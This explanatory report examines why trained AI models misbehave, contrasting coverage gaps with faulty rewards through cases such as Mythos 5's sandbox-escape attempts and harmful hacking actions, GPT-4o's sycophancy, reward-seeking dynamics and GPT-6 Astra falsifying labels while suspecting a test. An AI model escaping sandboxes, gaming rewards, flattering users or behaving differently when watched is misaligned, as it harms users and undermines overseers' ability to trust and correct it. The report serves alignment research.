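Anthropic found no single root cause in training. The most concrete lead is its decision to leave early versions of a few alignment environments out of Mythos 5's training. In some of these environments, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the environments and another without them but with a new penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable,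 and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the environments a mistake that likely contributed to the model's misalignment.

The versions differed in two ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The penalty may have contributed to the problem, because a model that loses points for asking may be less inclined to stop and check. In a later, more useful comparison, Anthropic continued training from a midway checkpoint with more alignment environments, then scored the result for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 with the extra environments and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is the best causal evidence in the case, though it comes from 12 simulated scenarios that a model graded, and it measures how the model reasoned rather than what it did.

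The distinction between biased reasoning and harmful action matters because the two are only loosely correlated across models. Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and ran its models through them.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to get out of a sandbox | Median biased reasoning score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 5 |
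| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 1 |

In the hacking exercise, the two newest models scored roughly 30%, much better than Mythos 5's 80% (lower is better). They did no better than Opus 4.7, and three other models scored between 12% and 27%. Mythos 5 was an outlier, so the improvement since then is mostly a return to the level of the other models. Opus 4.7 had a worse score for biased reasoning than Mythos 5 but did serious harm about a quarter as often. Extra alignment environments might therefore improve reasoning more than conduct. The rates are uncertain because the simulation software was set up to provoke bad behaviour, and models that concluded they were in a simulation were correct.

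Anthropic raises another possible gap. Many of its training environments are simulations, so models may have learned to assume that they are in one whenever they are unsure. Developers can't easily balance the simulations with practice on real systems. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. Most of these episodes came from faulty computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. But Opus 5, which did better in the replications, made this excuse more often than Mythos 5 on such tasks late in training (0.21% against 0.14%).

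The tests also contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the prompts stated that there was no internet access, which may have led the models to doubt that what they saw was real. The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident with Mythos 5, during an exercise with seven models and 122 runs in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The Record quotes the institute as saying that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

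Anthropic has since added the replications to its pre-release testing and expanded its set of alignment environments. It has also added monitors that stop a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

### GPT-4o and sensitive conversations

In its best-known case, OpenAI could point to a change in the rewards. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

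OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal can favour agreeable responses because users sometimes prefer them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

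That last detail makes a coverage gap less likely as the main cause. The earlier training had dealt with sycophancy reasonably well, and OpenAI's behaviour specification explicitly discourages it. But none of the company's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

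The timing makes this better causal evidence than there is in either Claude case. The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI undid it by restoring the previous version, so something in the update was responsible. It is less clear which part, because OpenAI reports no experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal alone. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed.

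In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the episode, OpenAI promised to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts. For GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, so it fixed the reward as well as the tests. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, gives OpenAI's own figures. In targeted tests, sycophantic responses fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

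The episode also revealed what looks like a coverage gap. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A training set that represents users well at first can develop gaps simply because people start using the model differently.

Some of these conversations are also so rare that a developer sampling ordinary chats would seldom find them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten of them, probably too few to teach a model much about how delusions vary between people. But OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of users show such possible signs in a given week, which is hundreds of thousands of people for a product with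 hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI therefore built examples for these situations. It wrote guides that describe what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and should not respond. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped. Some wrote ideal responses to use as demonstrations or reference points, and others rated the model's responses or advised on the approach. OpenAI also had over 90 physicians help build rubrics for conversations with many turns. The table compares the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with earlier models on deliberately difficult conversations.

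| Subject | Share of all messages | Responses that met OpenAI's guides, August version → October version | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.01% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The automated results look better than the clinicians' ratings. For severe symptoms, the share of responses that fell short dropped from 73% to 8% in the automated tests, a reduction of 89%, while clinicians found a reduction of 39%. The two reductions use different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. The automated tests also graded responses against the guides OpenAI had used to teach the model, and a model can learn to follow a guide without improving as much in a psychiatrist's judgement. Clinicians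 agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI estimates that responses that fall short of its guides became 65% to 80% less common in real use, so the work as a whole probably helped. The estimate doesn't show how much the clinicians' examples contributed, because OpenAI also revised its behaviour specification, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and expanded access to crisis hotlines. There was no comparison with a model trained on the same number of new examples without clinical input.

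OpenAI's October tests had included long conversations about self-harm, and it reported over 95% reliability on them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) then described a further gap, in which a request seems harmless unless the model connects it with something the user wrote much earlier, sometimes in a different chat. OpenAI updated its training for this and had a separate model write short notes about earlier warning signs. It reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it doesn't give the underlying rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown.

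Such conversations are now part of OpenAI's routine safety testing. With its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for users under 18. But *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that outside testers at Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas in October 2026.

The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Of these, the rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The training data may have covered these subjects poorly. Alternatively, a model may have fewer grounds to dispute a user's account of a spiritual experience, and raters may have rewarded agreement more on that subject than on others.

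### Telling a gap from a faulty reward

A successful remedy doesn't show which explanation is right. New examples of stopping at obstacles would help a model that had never learned what to do, and they may well also help one that a faulty reward had taught to push past obstacles. The improvement Anthropic got from its alignment environments is compatible with both explanations.

Changes over the course of training are more informative, because a model that learns bad behaviour from its rewards should show more of it as training goes on, whereas a gap gives no particular reason to expect an increase. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, and concludes that its environments probably don't encourage biased reasoning directly. They might still encourage it indirectly. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks could make it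 more persistent in general, and that persistence might produce serious biased reasoning only when a task has no permitted solution. Such cases would rarely show up in the training figures.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to get out of sandboxes more than others. In the spring of 2026 it found problems in over 10% of its training environments, including tasks that a model could only solve by cheating. It also trained a version of Opus 4.8 on environments that encourage reward hacking. This version carried out a simulated attack on an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did so. The experiment shows that faulty rewards can produce such behaviour, but it does not establish that they did so in Mythos 5, because it used a far higher concentration of faulty tasks than ordinary training does.

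In graded tasks, the two explanations, faulty rewards and missing examples, can also describe the same defect. If a task is impossible and the grader awards points for a forbidden workaround, the reward is wrong and the training set also lacks a case in which stopping is rewarded. Anthropic's alignment environments address both problems at once by blocking the legitimate solution to an existing task and rewarding the model for giving up. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint. The first would train with the faulty tasks removed and nothing added, and the second with the faulty tasks left in and tasks that reward stopping added. If the first copy stopped at obstacles, missing examples would be a poor explanation for the failure.

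## What theory says about finite examples

Even flawless rewards would leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a response, or a probability for each possible response, to every situation. Training searches for a policy that scores well on the examples. Usually a great many policies score equally well on the examples but act differently in other situations. Researchers call this *underspecification*.

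D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the idea its best-known statement two years before ChatGPT. They wrote about predictors, such as programs that diagnose disease from images. The expected loss of a predictor $f$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

where $P$ is the distribution that the training examples come from, $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, and $\ell$ the loss on one prediction. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors whose expected loss is about equally low. Testing on more data from $P$ can't separate them, because they do equally well on $P$. The equation $a + b = 10$ leaves the same kind of freedom: 5 and 5 solve it, and so do 9 and 1, but the two solutions disagree about $a - b$.

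D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a structural failure, where the training data rewards the wrong thing. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so a classifier had to use it to get the best possible score. In an underspecified case, a predictor that works as intended could score just as well, but nothing in the data makes the training procedure choose it. To detect such cases, they trained the same system several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The copies tied on ordinary tests but diverged on stress tests, which probe one particular behaviour. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

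The same distinction applies to behaviour training sets. A grader that rewards invented references causes a structural failure, while a set that contains only honest answers about bees leaves the model's behaviour elsewhere underspecified. Retraining with new random seeds could therefore help to tell a faulty reward from a coverage gap, since a faulty reward should push every copy the same way. For language models, a failure shared by every copy is weaker evidence of a faulty reward, because copies that start from the same pretrained model inherit the same tendencies and may all fail alike in situations the examples don't cover.

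### Counting the combinations

Suppose a developer describes each situation by ten features: the decision at stake, the subject, the language, the length of the conversation, the tools available, who is asking, the system prompt's instructions, how urgent the task is, whether anyone checks the work, and whether an honest solution exists. If each feature has five possible values, there are $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 combinations.

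Now suppose each combination has one right action and one wrong one, and the training set shows the right action in 1,000 of them. The other 9,764,625 combinations have no example, so $2^{9{,}764{,}625}$ policies fit the whole training set, a number with about 2.9 million digits. In any combination without an example, half of these policies take the wrong action. The examples alone therefore provide no evidence about what a model will do there.

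Models still generalise, because training doesn't pick among these policies at random. Nearly all of them are arbitrary mixtures of behaviour that a network is very unlikely to learn. The network's design, the training procedure and the pretraining make some policies much easier to reach than others, a tendency called *inductive bias*. For example, InstructGPT's mostly English data didn't rule out a policy of following instructions only in English. The model still sometimes followed instructions in other languages, so something besides those examples must have favoured the broader policy.

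Nobody can write 9.8 million careful examples, but a developer can aim for *pairwise coverage*, an idea from software testing. It requires every value of each feature to appear at least once with every value of each other feature. Ten features form 45 pairs, and if each feature has five values, each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. One example covers 45 of these, one for each pair of features, so the developer needs at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 examples. The true minimum is somewhat higher, because 25 examples can cover every combination without repeats only if there are six or fewer features, but it is still in the dozens.

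Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. For example, a model might invent sources only when the system prompt requires ten, the search engine returns six, and nobody checks the briefing. A pairwise set includes every two of these conditions together, but may have no example with all three. There are 15,000 three-way combinations and each example covers 120 of them, so 40 examples cover at most 32%. Full three-way coverage takes at least 125 examples, and four-way coverage at least 625. The hacking incidents with Claude models also combined three conditions: signs of simulation, signs of reality and the lack of any permitted solution.

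Covering a combination once also achieves less in training than in software testing. A tester who runs a faulty combination once will often see the bug, whereas one training example shifts the model's probabilities only a little. The count of combinations also depends entirely on which features are listed, so a set can cover every pair and still miss a failure that depends on an unlisted feature, such as whether the user mentioned a deadline in an earlier chat.

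### What a clean test result can establish

Testing can make up for some of this uncertainty, and simple probability gives the limit. If a model fails in a fraction $p$ of situations, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a single failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

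By the statistical *rule of three*, a developer who sees no failures in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be equally confident that it is below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures a day in a product that handles a million such situations daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

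The tests have to be independent. If a developer makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 scenarios a hundred times each, and the model's response depends mostly on the scenario, the prompts provide little more evidence than 30 tests, and the bound is around 10%.

They also have to resemble real use, which is harder to arrange. Suppose 1% of real situations are of a kind that the tests never include. The model might fail in all of them, so the bound on the overall rate is

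$$0.99 \times \frac{3}{n} + 0.01,$$

or 1.1% with 3,000 tests. However many tests the developer adds, it never drops below 1%. The same limit applies to Claude Opus 4.5's clean score on the honeypot tests, because nobody drew those scenarios at random from real use.

A model that recognises a test may create such a difference even if the scenario is realistic. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gives an example from September 2026 in *A Science of Scheming*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days to test the model and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

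### Degrees of distance from the examples

The term "out of distribution" covers everything from a slightly new question to a completely new kind of decision. A researcher who used to train vision networks has proposed a finer scale, illustrated with a network that learns to recognise forks. The last column applies the scale to invented citations.

| Position relative to the training data | Forks | Citations |
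|---|---|---|
| Inside it | Familiar forks, seen from angles held out of training | More short chats about bee studies |
| In a hole surrounded by it | Four tines, after training on three and five | A 20-turn chat, after training on 2 and 50 turns |
| Beyond it in one respect | Two or six tines, after training on three to five | Step 400 of a job, after training on up to 50 |
| Far outside it | A wooden two-tined fork, seen from below through a glass table against the light | An unattended job in another language, with new tools and a client who rejects short reference lists |

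On this scale, most evaluations are close to the training data, even those that count as out of distribution. Relying on a model trained as a chatbot to run large parts of the world would take it far outside that data. The scale also suggests where to add examples. Examples of new kinds of decision fill holes and extend the edges, while varying details that shouldn't affect the decision is like varying the lighting and the tablecloth.

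People may also disagree about whether an object with two tines is a fork, in which case the developers have to decide what they want before they can write the example. Similarly, training an assistant to be helpful to people doesn't settle how it should weigh other beings if humans turn out to be a tiny share of all those whose welfare might matter.

The main objection to the scale is that nobody knows what the relevant dimensions of language are. Camera angles and numbers of tines have a natural order, so four tines fall between three and five, but sequences of tokens have no such order. One could measure how improbable a text is according to the model, but using the model's own probabilities to define which inputs are unfamiliar to it is nearly circular.

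Maps on paper also give a poor idea of distance in a large model, which represents text as lists of thousands of numbers. Two random directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, typically within about one degree. A small random step will probably lead out of the region of the examples, because there are so many ways to leave it. Broadening a set without adding examples also makes it much sparser. Going from three values to five for each of the ten features above multiplies the number of combinations to cover by 165.

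A partial answer is that language models seem to represent abstract properties such as harmfulness or honesty, which may be the dimensions that matter. A model that represents honesty well could apply it in situations very unlike the examples. But it may equally represent "honesty when someone can check", and examples that people have checked fit both properties. To distinguish the two, some examples would have to reward honesty where the evidence available to the model suggests that nobody will check.

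### How much data would be enough

Some alignment researchers consider *outer alignment* (choosing the right training objective) solved once the training data correctly favours aligned behaviour over unaligned behaviour. For reinforcement learning, this means that some aligned policy earns a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy.

How much data developers will need determines how they can prevent mistakes. Experts can argue over each of 3,000 examples, which would be impossible with 3 million. Much research on data quality deals with answers that are too hard for people to judge, but ordinary carelessness could be just as damaging if it leads the data to favour the wrong policy. Developers can combine a small, carefully checked set with a large, rougher one. They would then need to know how likely a given mix of quality and quantity is to produce an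 aligned model.

No theory yet establishes how much human data is needed. One participant in the debate suggested using at most a hundred times as much as ordinary training from human feedback does, and said a few hundred hours of feedback would be a good target. He based both figures on intuition about how much models will learn from unlabelled text.

Critics of the data-quality view reply that data does not determine how a model generalises. Many policies, some good and some bad, are compatible with any achievable training loss, even if the labels are perfect. Critics also point out that saying the labels "favour" a behaviour is ambiguous. The labels may clearly mark one kind of behaviour as better, while training on them mainly gives the model knowledge and goals that have no simple relationship to the labels. They conclude that researchers should choose the data and the training method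 together, and explain why that combination should generalise well.

The defence is that outer alignment was only meant to be half of the problem, with robustness in new situations as the other half. This is consistent, but the two halves are hard to separate. A policy that behaves perfectly throughout training and badly elsewhere earns the same reward as an aligned one. The aligned policy earns more only if the training distribution includes situations in which the other policy would misbehave. So even on the data-quality view, developers can't avoid the problem of coverage.

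### Why varied practice can favour general strategies

If many policies fit the examples, the training process determines which one the model learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, which may include seeking reward.

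A simpler and earlier model, *Physics of RL*, helps to explain how this could happen. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into two groups. In one, the model reasons about what the grader will reward and acts on that. In the other, it uses a local skill, such as a good method for that particular task, without thinking about the reward. The basic dynamics resemble an equation from evolutionary biology:

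$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,(s_1 - s_0).$$

In this simplified form, $p$ is the share of attempts with the trait, $t$ is training time, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the average scores with and without the trait. The trait spreads if attempts that have it score better. With a constant advantage of 0.2, a trait that starts in 1% of attempts reaches half of them after 23 units of time. A trait that starts out a hundred times rarer, in 0.01% of attempts, takes 46 units, only twice as long.

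The scores also change as the model practises. *Physics of RL* uses the term *learnability* for how fast the model improves at a strategy. A strategy with no advantage at first can still win if the model improves at it faster than at the alternative.

Variety matters because of *transfer*, the extent to which practice in one environment helps in another. Take a budget of 10,000 attempts. Spread over 10 environments, it gives 1,000 attempts in each, and over 1,000 environments it gives 10. Suppose a local trick is useless outside its own environment, while practice with a general strategy carries over at half strength. For each environment, the effective practice is

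$$n\,\big(1 + (E-1)\,c\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts per environment, $E$ the number of environments and $c$ the transfer. Going from 10 environments to 1,000 cuts the practice behind a local trick from 1,000 attempts to 10. For the general strategy it falls only from 5,500 to 5,005. The added variety hardly helps the general strategy in absolute terms, but it leaves too little practice for the tricks to compete.

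*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion by training to convergence instead of on a fixed budget. In its simulations, reward-seeking increased with the number of environments, provided that it improved scores on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it took to become dominant.

A model could plausibly learn reward-seeking as a general strategy because it applies to every graded task. To learn it, the model has to be capable enough to work out what the grader rewards, and the training mustn't penalise long reasoning too heavily. On the training tasks, a reward-seeker may be indistinguishable from a model that does what its developers intended. The two would behave differently when the reward-seeker believes that nobody is grading, or that the grader rewards something the developers don't want. This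 is another case of underspecification, and adding more graded tasks might make it worse.

But the argument applies to any strategy that is useful for many tasks. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic transfers well too, and so might checking one's work or admitting failure, if the graders reward it. Reasoning about the grader may also add little, because a model still needs the specific skill each task requires, and thinking about the reward is then extra work. More varied training could therefore strengthen good general habits as easily as bad ones, depending on which habits earn rewards and how often the model tries them.

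The last condition can be hard to meet, because training can't reward behaviour that never happens. A behaviour that the model tries once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of 1,000. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this with games in which a familiar key usually works, and the agent has to switch to something else when it doesn't. Training improved the agent's choices even though it had used the key in most of the rewarded games. On new problems, it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. When switching was rarely needed, however, training strengthened the preference for the key and made the agent perform worse than before. The outcome depended on how often "switch after the default fails" succeeded across all the problems combined, rather than in any one problem.

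For a behaviour such as stopping at a genuine obstacle, this suggests that a developer needs plenty of rewarded examples overall but not one for every kind of obstacle. It also suggests that the starting model matters considerably. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, where early differences between behaviours grow during training. Demonstrations and pretraining could then affect the outcome by making a good behaviour common enough for the graded tasks to reinforce it.

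There is some evidence that reward-seeking grows during real training. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study that used machine-written documents to teach models what their grader favours and what another authority, such as users or the law, favours. The researchers tested model versions from different stages of reinforcement learning this way and found that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, after training it to reward-hack. Its average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

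The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find it when repeating the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The models differ in many ways, which makes the conflicting results hard to interpret. Neither study compares narrow training with varied training on the same budget, so the prediction about variety needs a separate test.

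*Physics of RL* acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic. It treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, reduces reward-seeking to a single quantity, and assumes that transfer from different environments adds linearly. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward, which is probably false. A simplified theory like this can show that a mechanism is possible and which quantities would drive it, but not that those quantities have the necessary values in any released system. Even if a framework measures selection accurately, someone still has to name the trait and detect it, and a model might seek reward without mentioning it in its reasoning.

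*Physics of RL* considers it hopeless to test such assumptions one by one on existing training runs. It proposes small experiments in which researchers set the advantage of reward-seeking themselves, train on each environment alone, and measure how much carries over to the others. They would then train on larger and larger groups of environments to test the model's prediction that reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting rate as the group grows.

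## Audits and surveys of what the sets contain

Anyone with access to a behaviour training set can measure what is in it without training a model. Deciding what to count is the hard part, and auditors do it in three main ways.

The simplest audit method uses a taxonomy, a list of categories such as fraud, privacy and hate speech. A person or a model sorts every example into a category, and the auditor compares each category's share of the training set with its share of a test set or of real use. The result is easy to read, but it reveals only gaps in categories that somebody thought to list. A taxonomy of harmful topics, for example, would not show whether the set lacks examples from late in a long task that a model carries out unsupervised.

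*Embeddings* don't require a list. An embedding model turns each text into a few hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The auditor clusters all the prompts and looks for clusters with many test prompts but few training prompts. Someone still has to read those clusters to find out what is missing. Closeness can also mislead, because two prompts that differ in one fact may call for opposite actions. For example, the paired tasks in SIGMA, where a project lead either does or doesn't permit an assistant to keep old data, would probably be very close together.

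An auditor can also train a classifier to guess whether a prompt came from the training set or the test set. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random training prompt. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the classifier separates the two sets perfectly.

### A worked audit of safety data

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a taxonomy and a classifier in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They drew their training set from two public collections of preference pairs, HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released from its early crowdwork, and PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o-mini check that the preferred response in each pair was safe and the rejected one unsafe, and only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs passed.

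In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because annotators chose the safer of two responses even when both were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. Kumar and colleagues call both problems inconsistencies, but the second arises partly because about half of Anthropic's early comparisons were about helpfulness. An auditor who counted only topics would have thought both datasets had many safety examples.

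GPT-4o-mini then sorted the remaining training prompts and the prompts of three safety benchmarks into eleven categories of harm and one for everything else. The table shows some of these categories, with the share of harmful responses from three models after two kinds of training.

| Category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful responses, standard training | Harmful responses, staged training |
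|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
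| **All categories under 5% of training** | 14.0% | 38.6% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| **All categories of 5% or more** | 86.3% | 61.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data together accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. A classifier separated the training prompts from each benchmark almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.964 to 0.998. When the researchers split the training set in half and tried to tell the halves apart, the AUC was 0.503, about what guessing would give.

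Those near-perfect scores are less informative than they look, because a classifier could separate the benchmarks from the training collections by style alone. The printed examples from AdvBench, one of the benchmarks, are commands to write a script or outline a plan, while those from the training collections are questions someone might type into a chat. This difference in style may have little effect on whether the model should refuse. The taxonomy is cruder, but it identifies a difference that plausibly matters.

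"Standard training" in the table is direct preference optimisation with the pairs in random order. The staged version goes from easy pairs to hard ones. To measure difficulty, the researchers have the model respond to each prompt before training and compute

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-}),$$

where $e_{\hat{y}}$, $e_{y^+}$ and $e_{y^-}$ are the embeddings of the model's own response, the safe response and the unsafe one, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. A high $m$ means that the model already responds much like the safe example, so the pair is easy. The researchers sort the pairs by $m$ and train on the easiest third, then the middle third, then the hardest. Within each stage, the share of pairs available grows roughly with the square root of the time elapsed, so a quarter of the way through, the model practises on the easier half. After each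 stage, the model trained so far becomes the new reference model.

Staged training cut harmful responses by about three quarters in both the thin and the well-filled categories. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the thin categories gained the most, which is true in percentage points (a fall of 22.2, compared with 12.1). But the models failed 1.8 times as often in the thin categories as in the others under standard training, and still 1.7 times as often under staged training. The method therefore made better use of all the examples but did little to close the relative gap between the groups. The starting models were also unusual, because their safety training had been deliberately removed. On the ordinary released versions, the harmful response rate after standard training was already below 7% on every benchmark, which left little to improve.

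Models can learn a category badly even when the training set has many examples of it. Illegal activity made up over a quarter of the training prompts, yet under standard training the models gave harmful responses to 21.6% of the test prompts in that category. Child sexual abuse made up less than 1% of the training prompts, and the models gave no harmful responses in that category. Some categories, such as illegal activity, are probably harder because it is less obvious what counts as helping with a crime, so the differences in failure rates can't all be due to coverage.

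The worst category was "other, or not clearly harmful", at 51.8%. A developer can't do much with that figure, because the prompts may have nothing in common except that they fit none of the taxonomy's named categories. Overly strict grading probably doesn't explain the figure. GPT-4o-mini also judged the responses, and in a check on 200 of them it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had accepted a response that they considered unsafe. The check didn't cover how well it sorted prompts into categories.

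The size of a set is an even poorer guide than its category shares. The researchers repeated the experiment with 45,175 pairs from another collection, BeaverTails, which was four times as many pairs but from only 4,617 prompts. After standard training on this set, the Llama model gave harmful responses to 72% of the benchmark prompts, compared with 22% after training on the smaller set. The BeaverTails labels also seem to be noisier, so the lack of variety may not be the main reason for the higher rate.

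A finished model's scores also vary widely between categories. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models on 215 categories. In tests of resistance to jailbreaks, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points out of 100. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. They could only query the models, so they couldn't check whether the weak categories had few training examples.

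### Coverage maps from chip and vehicle testing

Engineers who test computer chips and self-driving vehicles also face far more combinations of conditions than they can try. Many use *coverage-driven verification*. They choose dimensions that seem to matter, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers, and combine pairs of them into buckets, such as snow on a roundabout. They fill each bucket with scenarios in which everything else is random, then record how thoroughly they have tested it and how often the system failed. They use the results to decide which buckets to split, which dimensions to add and where to test next.

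In a post on the blog of the vehicle-testing company Foretellix, Yoav Hollander, who helped to originate the method, proposes using it for alignment. His suggested dimensions include the type of temptation, the AI's role, what it knows, the severity of the outcome and the constitutional principle at stake. In an invented example, an AI chief executive tempted by profit fails in 0.5% of runs at 23% of the planned coverage, and an AI assistant tempted by self-preservation fails in 1.1% at full coverage. The lower rate does not show that the first case is safer. If the plan called for 800 runs per case, that rate comes from one failure in 184 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

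Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) uses the example of a medical AI to show why crossing dimensions helps. In the AI's training cases, a doctor tends to be present when the patient is seriously ill. The AI should learn to be careful when the case is severe, but it may instead learn to be careful when a doctor is watching. Both rules fit nearly all the training data. If severity and supervision are separate dimensions, the map has a bucket for severe cases with no doctor, and testing the model on those cases reveals which rule it learned.

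Hollander proposes using the same map to guide training. Developers would write stories or other examples for each bucket, train, test, and add material where the model fails. When they found a failure, they would vary its details to see how far the problem extends, then work out whether the bucket had too few examples or nobody had thought of the situation. Hollander calls the second kind of failure a *spec bug*. Nobody can list spec bugs in advance, though they are obvious once found. He gives the real example of a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing, because nobody had written down that a robot doing nothing can be unsafe.

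Anthropic's fanout already varies its documents systematically. Hollander adds a single map for both examples and test results, so that a failure shows where examples may be missing. He describes the Foretellix proposal as an argument for importing a method, not as a result. He acknowledges that an AI that runs companies could face an unlimited variety of businesses and strategies, so the list of dimensions might never be final, and that the method works less well against a model that deliberately deceives its testers. If testers stop finding failures, the remaining risk may be low, their tests may have got stuck, or the model may have adapted to the tests.

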